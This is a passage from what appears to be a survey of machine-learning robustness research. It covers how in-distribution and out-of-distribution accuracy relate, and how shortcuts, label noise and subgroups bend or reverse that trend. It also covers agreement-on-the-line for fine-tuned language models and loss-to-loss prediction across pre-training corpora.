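Some of the inconsistency is probably noise. OPT is close to chance on PAWS and two of the other datasets, so its remainders there are nearly meaningless. Models trained on so few examples also vary a lot from run to run. Three of the seven datasets (ANLI, HANS and PAWS) are challenge sets, and agreement might be better among ordinary datasets.

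## Shifts that bend or reverse the trend

The V shape in BOSS and the reversal between SST-2 and IMDb have counterparts in image classification. The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The task is to detect whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the OOD test uses images from a hospital that contributed none to the training set. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level expected from random guessing, to 95%.

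Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't help either, and training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) lists traces of staining and sample collection among the cues a model may wrongly learn to use.

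Miller and colleagues also suspected a problem with the test set, because patches from one slide look alike and thousands of them may contain far fewer independent examples. To simulate this, they built CIFAR-10 sets from many altered copies of a few pictures. Repetition in the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than repetition in the training set did. A reading test with many questions about a few passages could have the same problem.

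Adding independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures also breaks the line, and the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures themselves, R² was 0.93. The Gaussian toy model, in which probit accuracy is signal divided by spread, explains the difference. Suppose one classifier has signal 1 and spread 1, and another signal 2 and spread 2. Both have a probit of 1, or 84% accuracy. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the spreads to √2 and √5, so accuracy falls to 76% for the first classifier and 81% for the second. If the noise had multiplied both spreads by the same factor, the two accuracies would have stayed equal.

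### When a shortcut stops working

*Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) defines a spurious feature for language models as one that predicts the label in the training data but not in every test. An example is word overlap in natural language inference, the shortcut that may explain the V in BOSS. In MNLI, word overlap usually goes with entailment. But "The lawyer who called the judge left early" does not entail "The judge left early", even though the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

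Suppose there are two labels, and a model that reads for meaning gets 80% of pairs right on any test. Guessing from word overlap gets 90% right on the ID test. If a model uses overlap on a share s of the pairs, chosen at random, and reads the rest, then

accuracy = s × (accuracy of the overlap rule) + (1 − s) × 80%.

The table applies this to two invented shifts. Overlap still works fairly well in one and usually misleads in the other.

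| Share of pairs judged by overlap | ID test (rule 90% right) | Mild shift (rule 85% right) | Harmful shift (rule 30% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 55% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 30% |

Relying on overlap raises ID accuracy in every row. It also raises OOD accuracy as long as the overlap rule is more than 80% accurate on the new test. The same models with the same shortcut therefore produce a rising line under the mild shift and a falling line under the harmful one.

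The trend also depends on which models are compared. If the model in the middle row learned to read with 90% accuracy, its ID accuracy would rise from 85% to 90% and its accuracy under the harmful shift from 55% to 60%. A plot of models that differ mainly in reading skill would therefore slope upward even under the harmful shift.

### Inverse trends in real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed falling trends because they compared too narrow a range of models. They returned to Camelyon17 with ten copies of one network, each pre-trained from a different random start. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten random starts and one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained about 24,000 more with a penalty that pushed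 the 24 classifiers in each group to rely on different features.

For nearly every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose during ordinary training, although the range of ID accuracy was narrow. The pattern was obvious across the more varied models, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then declined. By contrast, image models fine-tuned on ImageNet had lost effective robustness during training but still gained OOD accuracy.

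When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar ID accuracy but widely different OOD accuracy. Many studies choose the checkpoint with the best ID score, which can hide a trade-off in the same way.

Inverse trends also appeared, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. One of these, WildTime-arXiv, is a text dataset where models classify research papers and the shift is the passage of time. The training pass with the best ID accuracy often did not have the best OOD accuracy.

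Teney and colleagues also re-examined published results and found an inverse trend on three inference benchmarks with severe shifts. Question-answering results from the same researchers showed a positive trend on milder shifts. In another study they cite, BERT models that differed only in their random starts scored about the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS, an inference test built around shortcuts such as word overlap.

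These results don't show how common reversals are, and Teney and colleagues say the frequency is hard to estimate. Many of their Camelyon17 models came from a method that few developers would use, one designed to produce unusual classifiers. The results from ordinary training are therefore stronger evidence that reversals happen in practice.

### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels in the training data can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted whether a digit was below five. They then corrupted some of the labels and trained networks to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy when few labels were corrupted, but fell as ID accuracy rose when many were.

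They repeated the experiment on satellite images, using a training set in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. They trained more than 400 models.

| Training labels | Fitted every training example? | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | No, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

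The spurious link between region and label was therefore not enough to reverse the trend here. The models also had to memorise wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues explain this with nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the task. A model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by using details that set it apart from correctly labelled ones. Each detail gets a small weight, which does little harm on ID data. But if a shift moves many of these details in an unhelpful direction, the small errors add up.

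In an invented case, a linear classifier gives an example a score of 1, and any score above 0 is correct. Every nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1, and the shift lowers each feature by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 nuisance features, the score drops by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the classifier gets the example wrong 16% of the time. With 100, the score drops by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the error rate is 84%. The average drop grows in proportion to the number of features, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

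More data may not help, because at a fixed error rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with linear models, adding data always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong.

These experiments used images and simulated data, and the satellite set had far more label errors than a carefully made text dataset should have. But Teney and colleagues found falling trends without adding any errors. For language models, the risk of a falling trend is probably greatest when a developer fine-tunes for many passes on a small, noisy dataset.

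### Failures inside a good average

A rising trend on a whole test can hide a falling one on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search method called OODSelect to find such parts:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data, and record which OOD examples each one gets right.
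2. Choose a subset size, and search for the OOD examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with ID accuracy across models.
3. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Full OOD test | Largest subset with a falling trend | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (text) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 710 |
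| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 1,800 |
| Camelyon17, one held-out hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 944 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 2,980 |
| Objects in different artistic styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 2,804 |

The language models tested on CivilComments ranged from BERT to GPT-2. On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test and −0.60 for the 55,000 images that OODSelect chose. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models missed most often, so OODSelect was not simply picking hard examples. The negative correlations weakened but remained when the models used to select the examples had different architectures from those used to check the result.

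MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A subset this large can include many examples on which a shortcut works, because a negative correlation can accompany a very small drop in accuracy. Under the mild shift in the word-overlap example, the rule is wrong on 15 of every 100 pairs. As models move from reading the pairs to relying on word overlap, accuracy on those 15 falls from 80% to zero. Adding 50 pairs on which the rule works gives a subset of 65, and accuracy on it still falls, from 80% to 77%. Nearly two thirds of the test then has a falling trend, although the rule is wrong on only 15% of the test. The ID test would contain such a subset too, because the rule is wrong on 10% of its pairs.

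Label problems could also contribute to the CivilComments result. People disagree about what is toxic, and a better model may disagree more often with a wrong label. A subset could also contain mostly toxic comments, and that kind of imbalance may explain the falling trend on AdvCivil. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the balance of labels on the X-rays, where 39% of the selected images and 38% of the full test showed no disease. The same check matters for CivilComments. In their preprint, they called the rising line "often an artifact" of mixing different examples, but they softened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

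When vision-language models were used zero-shot, their accuracy on the selected images rose with ID accuracy instead of falling, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling this robustness. The models had not been fine-tuned on the ID data, so both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar, or both may have been in the models' web training data. The same uncertainty applies to prompted language models.

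### What a clean line is evidence of

A straight rising line has two competing interpretations. The more optimistic one is that robustness follows accuracy, so developers should mostly work on accuracy. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) provides some of the best support for this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training algorithms on seven image datasets with several domains each. Carefully implemented standard training, which minimises average error on the training data, performed as well as the best methods designed for new domains.

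Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such results reflect the tests more than the methods. If a shortcut still works on the OOD test, a method that avoids it gains nothing and may lose accuracy. This happens under the mild shift in the word-overlap example, where the model that never uses overlap comes last. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to measure robustness to spurious features but contains no shift that makes those features harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such features, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still have the line.

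Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a risk in using models to diagnose collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well at any hospital with similar records and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. According to the article, the team's analysis of Civil Comments found that spurious correlations are a concern for text too.

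The optimists' best reply is that we should use real data to decide which shifts matter. If a shortcut works across most of the data sources a model will encounter, average accuracy is a reasonable guide, and a feature that keeps predicting the label is arguably not spurious. Preferring benchmarks where accuracies don't fall on a line also creates the same sampling problem as in BOSS, since we can't tell from the exceptions alone how often the line holds.

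Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues respond that a biased association can persist across many sources and still harm the people it misdescribes. Averaging over all those sources would hide the harm.

The linear trend between accuracy on two tests can be used to forecast average accuracy on similar data, as optimists argue, but critics are right that it is poor evidence that models avoid shortcuts. Miller and colleagues themselves advised against working only on in-distribution accuracy.

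*ODP-Bench* (2025) offers some independent support for the critics' explanation. It tests algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. The algorithms failed on datasets whose subgroups had a strong spurious link to the label. But when the seven object classes of PACS were tested separately, five algorithms ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Dividing a test into groups therefore doesn't by itself make accuracy unpredictable.

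### Requirements for a language testbed

To find out when one score predicts another, a language testbed needs more than a large number of models:

- It should include ordinary changes of source as well as shifts that make a known shortcut fail, and report them separately.
- It should vary the strength of the shortcut. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) does this by resampling annotated datasets such as CivilComments, so that a chosen share of training examples has a label that agrees with a given attribute. A researcher could use the same approach to find the point at which a rising trend turns down.
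- The models should differ in random starts, training length and training method as well as architecture. Researchers should keep checkpoints with lower ID accuracy and plot each training run separately, since Teney and colleagues' falling trends vanished when they did neither.
- The tests need many independent passages and writers. Ten thousand questions about 50 articles may be a much smaller test than it looks.
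- Researchers should publish each model's answer to each question, along with the balance of labels and an estimate of labelling errors. Others can then search for failing subsets and check whether bad labels explain them.
- They should also record who wrote and labelled the text where possible. Lin and colleagues point out that such differences may be invisible in the text itself, so estimates that adjust only for visible differences can be too optimistic.
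- Fine-tuned and prompted models need separate trend lines. A shortcut learned from the ID training set can produce a falling trend among fine-tuned models, while prompted models that never saw that set may have learned different shortcuts from the web.

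## Fine-tuned language models from different corpora on one line

Fitting a trend line normally requires correct answers for both tests, but developers often have none for new text. A clinic, for example, may have thousands of patient letters and nobody free to label them. One method estimates the line without those labels, and researchers who tried it on language models also found that models pre-trained on different corpora shared one accuracy line.

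### Agreement in place of labels

The agreement between two models is the share of examples on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. In question answering, where two answers may overlap only partly, it is the F1 score of one model's answers measured against the other's.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts, nearly all involving images. When the accuracies fell on a line, the agreements between pairs of models did too, with almost the same slope a and intercept b. For any two models i and j, on probit axes,

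Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of i) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of i) + b

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement of i and j) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement of i and j) + b.

Only the first equation needs labels for the shifted test, so a developer without them can estimate a and b from the second equation. On ImageNetV2, the slope was 0.946 for accuracy and 0.972 for agreement. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, neither followed a line well, with an R² of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. So if agreement fits a line poorly, ID accuracy probably won't predict OOD accuracy well either.

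In an invented example, a developer has three models, A, B and C, and no labels for the new text.

| Pair | Agreement on the ID test | Agreement on the new text |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 76.6% |
| A and C | 85% | 70.2% |
| B and C | 80% | 64.6% |

On probit axes these points lie on a line with slope 0.8 and intercept −0.3. Model A has 88% ID accuracy, which corresponds to a probit of 1.175. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.64, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 73.9% on the new text.

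It isn't obvious why this should work, since two models can agree on a wrong answer. Two models with 80% accuracy on a two-label task would agree on 68% of examples if their errors were independent, but real models agree more than their accuracies imply. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) proved that with this extra agreement, accuracies must follow a roughly linear trend unless the shift is large. Their result explains the accuracy line but not why the agreement line should match it. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* provides guarantees that the lines match, but only for linear classifiers on Gaussian data.

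The method can also fail because two models that both rely on word overlap will agree with each other even where that shortcut gives wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that predictions based on agreement will systematically overestimate accuracy when the training data contain a spurious correlation.

### Runs that agree too much

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained from scratch for many passes through the data, which gave the networks time to diverge. Fine-tuned language models start from the same pre-trained weights and change much less. Rahul Saxena, Taeyoun Kim and colleagues suspected that such models would still make the same mistakes as one another, and tested this in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*.

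Shared mistakes would make the prediction inaccurate. Suppose pairs of the three invented models agreed on 88%, 83% and 78% of the new text, almost as often as on the ID test. The fitted line would then run close to the diagonal and predict 86% accuracy for model A, which is 12 points too high.

For the language experiments, Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, in 450 separate runs. They trained on SQuAD and tested on SquadShifts, or trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI and on MNLI's unfamiliar genres. Within each group of runs, only one thing varied besides the length of training:

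- the random starting values of the head, the small layer added for the task
- the order of the training examples
- the choice of training examples, with each run getting its own random 10%

The table gives the average prediction error as a percentage of the actual score. An error of 6.34% is about 4.4 points for a model with an F1 of 70.

| What varied | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
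| Starting values of the head | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Order of examples | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Choice of examples | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that only random heads reliably make the two lines match. Runs that shared a starting head agreed too often on the shifted data, as in the invented example. Starting each run from a new random head apparently makes the runs diverge enough to make different errors, though Saxena and colleagues offer no theory of why the head matters more than the data.

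Random heads have a smaller advantage for language than for images. With CLIP features and a trained head, the error on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures was 15% with random heads and over 35% with either alternative. For BERT on the Amazon reviews, random heads gave an error of 14.7%, slightly better than the 16.6% from reordering the examples. When the researchers trained only the head of GPT2-Medium on MNLI, varying the choice of examples gave an error of 5.3% on SNLI, slightly better than the 5.9% from random heads. Random heads are therefore usually the best choice, but other sources of variety sometimes do just as well.

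### Eleven base models

Mixing models with different pre-training could have broken the method altogether. Image models pre-trained on different collections can follow different accuracy lines, and there is then no single line to estimate. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven base models on the same tasks:

- OPT with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters
- all four sizes of GPT-2
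- a small GPT-Neo model
- Llama 2 7B, and Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, which are versions of it trained to follow instructions

The models' pre-training data included different mixtures of books, stories, news, Reddit posts and the Pile, a large public text collection. After fine-tuning, all eleven models fell on one accuracy line for each shift, and the agreement between models followed nearly the same line.

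Predictions from this mixed group were more accurate than those from the single-model runs in the table above on Amazon reviews and SNLI, and about as accurate on Reddit posts. The average error was 3.6% on both Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, and 2.9% on SNLI. The best methods based on the models' own confidence had errors of 7.3% on Amazon reviews, 9.2% on Reddit posts and 3.8% on SNLI, although on the two question-answering shifts, Amazon and Reddit, these methods predicted exact match instead of F1.

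This is the most direct evidence so far against the corpus claim for fine-tuned language models, but the eleven models represent only four families, because Alpaca and Vicuna share Llama 2's pre-training. Corpus, architecture and size also vary together across those families. Three of the six shifts (new Wikipedia articles, the *New York Times* and MNLI's other genres) barely lowered scores, so models from different corpora had little chance to fall on different lines.

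When Saxena and colleagues predicted every model's Amazon score from one shared line, the average error was 4.9%, or about 3.5 points at an F1 of 70. Errors of that size could also easily hide small differences between corpora, such as one corpus raising F1 by a point or two.

### Are text corpora more alike than image collections?

Saxena and colleagues suspect that the models fall on one line because their pre-training corpora are much more homogeneous than those of image models, but they did not test this.

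*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives this idea some indirect support. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping web data could be a cause, but so could similar architectures and similar training on human feedback. Some of the answers may also have been in the training data.

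Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared the corpora more directly by training a small language model to identify which one a passage came from. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb all come from Common Crawl's web archive and were filtered similarly, yet the classifier was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

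Some of the difference is layout. After Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and other formatting, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell from 87% to 72%. The remaining clues are in vocabulary and content, and each model best predicts text from the corpus it was trained on.

So even closely related web corpora are not interchangeable, and books, news and Reddit posts should differ more. Classifiers can also tell large image collections apart, as Mansour and Heckel note, so text doesn't look like a special case. Still, a classifier may rely on differences that don't affect reading comprehension, so models trained on easily distinguished corpora could answer questions about product reviews roughly equally well.

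### Did fine-tuning remove the difference?

The other explanation is that the models did differ after pre-training, and training on the same SQuAD or MNLI examples made them behave alike.

Saxena and colleagues tested zero-shot question answering on checkpoints of OLMo 7B from different points in its pre-training. ID and OOD scores were only weakly related, so the checkpoints varied widely in effective robustness, even though they came from a single training run. The two scores were more closely related across fine-tuned models from four families. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because Saxena and colleagues don't report fine-tuning the same checkpoints, and zero-shot F1 also depends on how wordy the answers are.

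A much larger study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), found that model rankings agree more across benchmarks after fine-tuning. It ranked 61 models from six families on each of 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning them on that benchmark's training data. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

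Their explanation is that some models were trained on more material resembling a given test than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had argued that this may be why one model family appears better than another. Fine-tuning every model on the same task data evens out this preparation, but the models still differ in ability. Among base models, the error in predicting text before fine-tuning still predicted their benchmark scores afterwards. Models that differ mainly in one general ability would fall on a line, as the eleven did.

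But Zhang and colleagues prepared each model separately for every benchmark, whereas a model trained on SQuAD gets no preparation for Amazon reviews. Their result shows that equal preparation removes many differences between models, but it doesn't show that training on one source removes those differences on tests from another.

Image classifiers can share a line after fine-tuning even when their pre-training data are obviously different. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pre-trained classifiers on either ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photos, and fine-tuned them on the wildlife-camera task. With equal numbers of pre-training images, the two sources gave similar effective robustness. Even pre-training only on ImageNet's inanimate objects worked as well as pre-training only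 on its animals, although every class in the wildlife task is an animal. A shared line among language models therefore doesn't require similar corpora.

Fine-tuning doesn't erase every effect of pre-training, though, as Andreassen and colleagues saw on ObjectNet. Ramanujan and colleagues found that cutting the amount of pre-training data lowered the line. Pre-training on 25,000 images still helped noticeably, but 5,000 images were about as good as no pre-training. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), models pre-trained on two of the largest collections, LAION-2B and OpenAI's, were less robust after ordinary fine-tuning than models pre-trained on smaller ones.

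Language models with similar accuracy on one test can also differ widely on another after light fine-tuning. Boglioni and colleagues trained OPT 30B and OLMo 2 32B on 128 MNLI examples, and the models scored 89.0% and 87.4% on MNLI. On SciTail, the school-science test, OPT scored 74.7% and OLMo 53.7%. On SNLI, the shifted test that Saxena and colleagues used, the gap was only five points, much less than the variation between runs. The gap may therefore depend as much on the choice of test as on the small number of training examples.

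Fine-tuning is the better-supported explanation for the single line, but the corpora may also have taught the models much the same things, and nobody seems to have separated the two explanations. Doing so would require plotting models that differ only in their corpus on the same tests, before and after fine-tuning. If separate lines merged after fine-tuning, fine-tuning would be responsible. If there was only one line from the start, the second explanation is probably right.

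### Written answers and newer models

Most of these experiments used models that mark an answer in the passage or choose a label. Saxena and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write its answers. Because this setup has no head to randomise, they varied the starting values of LoRA's added weights, the order of examples or the choice of examples. Each of the three made the agreement line match the accuracy line. They suggest that choosing each word from the whole vocabulary already creates enough variety. Models from the GPT and OPT families that wrote their answers also shared a line on each of the four SquadShifts sets. The average error on Amazon reviews was about three F1 points. Longer writing has not been tested.

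Agreement between models is a less dependable guide to accuracy when they are used without fine-tuning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all pairs of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If the most accurate models also share mistakes on new text, their agreement will overstate their accuracy there.

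Two approaches avoid parts of this problem. *Operadic consistency* (2026) calculates a consistency score from a model's own outputs. Using results from eleven other models, it predicted a twelfth model's accuracy on a question-answering dataset to within about three points. The twelfth model needs no labels, but the other eleven need them on that same dataset, so the method can't help a clinic that has labelled nothing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applies equal preparation to tests that have no training set. It trains each model on one example and then on the test's own questions through reinforcement learning. Model rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more alike, which suggests that fine-tuning on labelled data is not the only way to even out differences between models.

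## Loss on one text predicting loss on another: 6,000 checkpoints

Language models pre-trained on different corpora fell on one line after fine-tuning on the same examples, possibly because the fine-tuning had removed differences between them. Testing models straight after pre-training avoids that problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in 2025 with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They trained models from scratch, changed one factor at a time, and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve relating loss on one text to loss on another. Changing the corpus moved the curve far more than any other change did. The closest counterpart for vision-language models is the set of experiments that Fang, Nguyen and their colleagues ran on CLIP's training images, which had the same main result.

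### Loss in place of accuracy

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A token that the model gave a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one it gave a 1% chance has a loss of 4.61, so lower is better.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and a second cuts it into 200. A model using the first has an average loss of 2.8, and a model using the second has an average loss of 3.5. The second model looks worse, but both have a total loss of 700 on the same passage. To compare such models, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used bits per byte:

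bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Both models score 1.01.

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers recorded the loss on the correct answer. They calculated it from the probability the model gave to the words of that answer after the question, without using the wrong options.

This measure can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 2% chance early in training and a 10% chance later, while the most likely wrong answer stays at 12%. The model gets the question wrong both times, but its loss falls from 3.91 to 2.30. Small models are in this state for much of their training. The Mamba models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on educational web pages never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school-science questions, yet their loss on its correct answers followed a smooth curve.

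### The shifted power law

The formula for the curve comes from an earlier study with a single model design. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six corpora, and found that one loss predicts another through a shifted power law:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀.

- L₀ is the model's loss on the reference text, here new text from its own pre-training corpus.
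- L₁ is the same model's loss on another text or test.
- E₀ is the floor for the reference text, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited training data. It is above zero because nobody can always know the next word.
- E₁|₀ is the floor on the other test for a model trained on the reference corpus.
- K sets how much loss above the second floor goes with a given loss above the first.
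- κ (kappa) sets how the curve bends. At κ = 1 it is a straight line.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues published fitted values for predicting loss on four tests, including HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, from loss on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The fitted values are K = 0.93, κ = 1.08, E₀ = 1.97 and E₁|₀ = 2.12. A model with a loss of 2.97 on FineWeb-Edu is 1.00 above the floor, E₀. Since 1.00 to any power is 1.00, its predicted HellaSwag loss is 0.93 + 2.12 = 3.05. ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, has K = 4.68, κ = 0.36 and E₁|₀ = 0.07. The table shows the predicted loss on both tests as the distance between FineWeb-Edu loss and E₀ halves twice.

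| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Distance above the floor | Predicted HellaSwag loss | Predicted ARC-Easy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 1.00 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 0.50 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

HellaSwag loss falls at almost the same rate as FineWeb-Edu loss. ARC-Easy loss falls about twice as fast over the first step and about three times as fast over the second. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that science questions resemble a rare part of the corpus, which models learn only when they are large or late in training. Models trained on ordinary web text show the opposite pattern on computer code. There κ is above 1, so each further improvement on web text helps less with code.

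Subtracting the floors and taking logarithms gives

log(L₁ − E₁|₀) = log K + κ × log(L₀ − E₀),

which is a straight line with slope κ. The transformation does the same job as logit scaling does for accuracy, but it is more flexible. The logit is the same for every dataset, whereas researchers have to estimate the floors from the models they are plotting.

They do so by fitting a second formula to models of many sizes:

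L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit supplies the rest. For FineWeb-Edu, the fitted values predict a loss of 2.37 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. The power law then turns that into a HellaSwag loss of 2.46.

Floors are hard to estimate because no model comes near them. The estimated ARC-Easy floor of 0.07 is hard to believe because reaching it would require near-certainty about the exact wording of every answer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that their floor estimates are bad where their fits fail. They also used small models to predict how a model with 3.3 billion parameters would do after training on a new corpus, with an average error of 1.6% on HellaSwag and 10.2% on ARC-Easy.

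### Changing the corpus

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama and Mamba models on three corpora: FineWeb-Edu, the general web pages of C4, and a version of the Pile without copyrighted works. They added models other groups had released, and evaluated all the models on five bodies of text and nine multiple-choice tests. Most curves are based on 200 to 800 checkpoints.

The table shows their largest models after about 8 billion tokens of training. PIQA tests physical common sense, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects. The average also includes ARC-Challenge.

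| Training corpus | Model | FineWeb-Edu text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Llama, 417M | 3.32 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba, 421M | 3.32 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama, 417M | 3.29 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba, 421M | 3.31 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
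| FineWeb-Edu | Llama, 417M | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba, 421M | 2.90 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 2.14 | 3.88 |

The four models trained on the Pile or C4 make the cleanest comparison. They have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, which none of them trained on, so any difference between them on the tests is like a difference in OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy. The C4 models are better on HellaSwag by about 0.3 and on PIQA by about 0.4, but worse on ARC-Easy by about 0.3. Llama and Mamba show the same pattern despite their very different designs, which is good evidence for the corpus claim.

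Most of this doesn't show in the average, because the gains and losses nearly cancel. No corpus is best on everything, just as none of Nguyen and colleagues' six image sources was. FineWeb-Edu gives the lowest loss on science and exam questions, and C4 gives the lowest on everyday scenes and physical common sense.

FineWeb-Edu's large lead in average loss deserves some caution because it comes mostly from MMLU, where loss is erratic. Llama's average loss is 0.64 lower after training on FineWeb-Edu than after training on the Pile, and MMLU accounts for 0.44 of that. A slightly smaller Llama, with 365 million parameters, had an MMLU loss of 3.52 after training on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 2.24 for the larger one, but the two models' losses on each of the other four tests differed by at most 0.13. The answer in MMLU is usually a single letter. If it was here, the loss may largely measure whether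 a model predicts a letter at that point, which depends on format more than knowledge.

Models trained on the Pile followed a slightly different curve from models trained on a copy with its duplicate documents removed, so even a modest change to the training corpus can move the curve.

### Changing everything else

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the size of each effect as the area between the fitted curves before and after a change, over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte. No model can reach the bottom of that range, so comparing rows is more informative than the values themselves.

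| What changed | Versions compared | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | FineWeb-Edu, C4, the Pile | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba | 0.02 |
| Size | About 60 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
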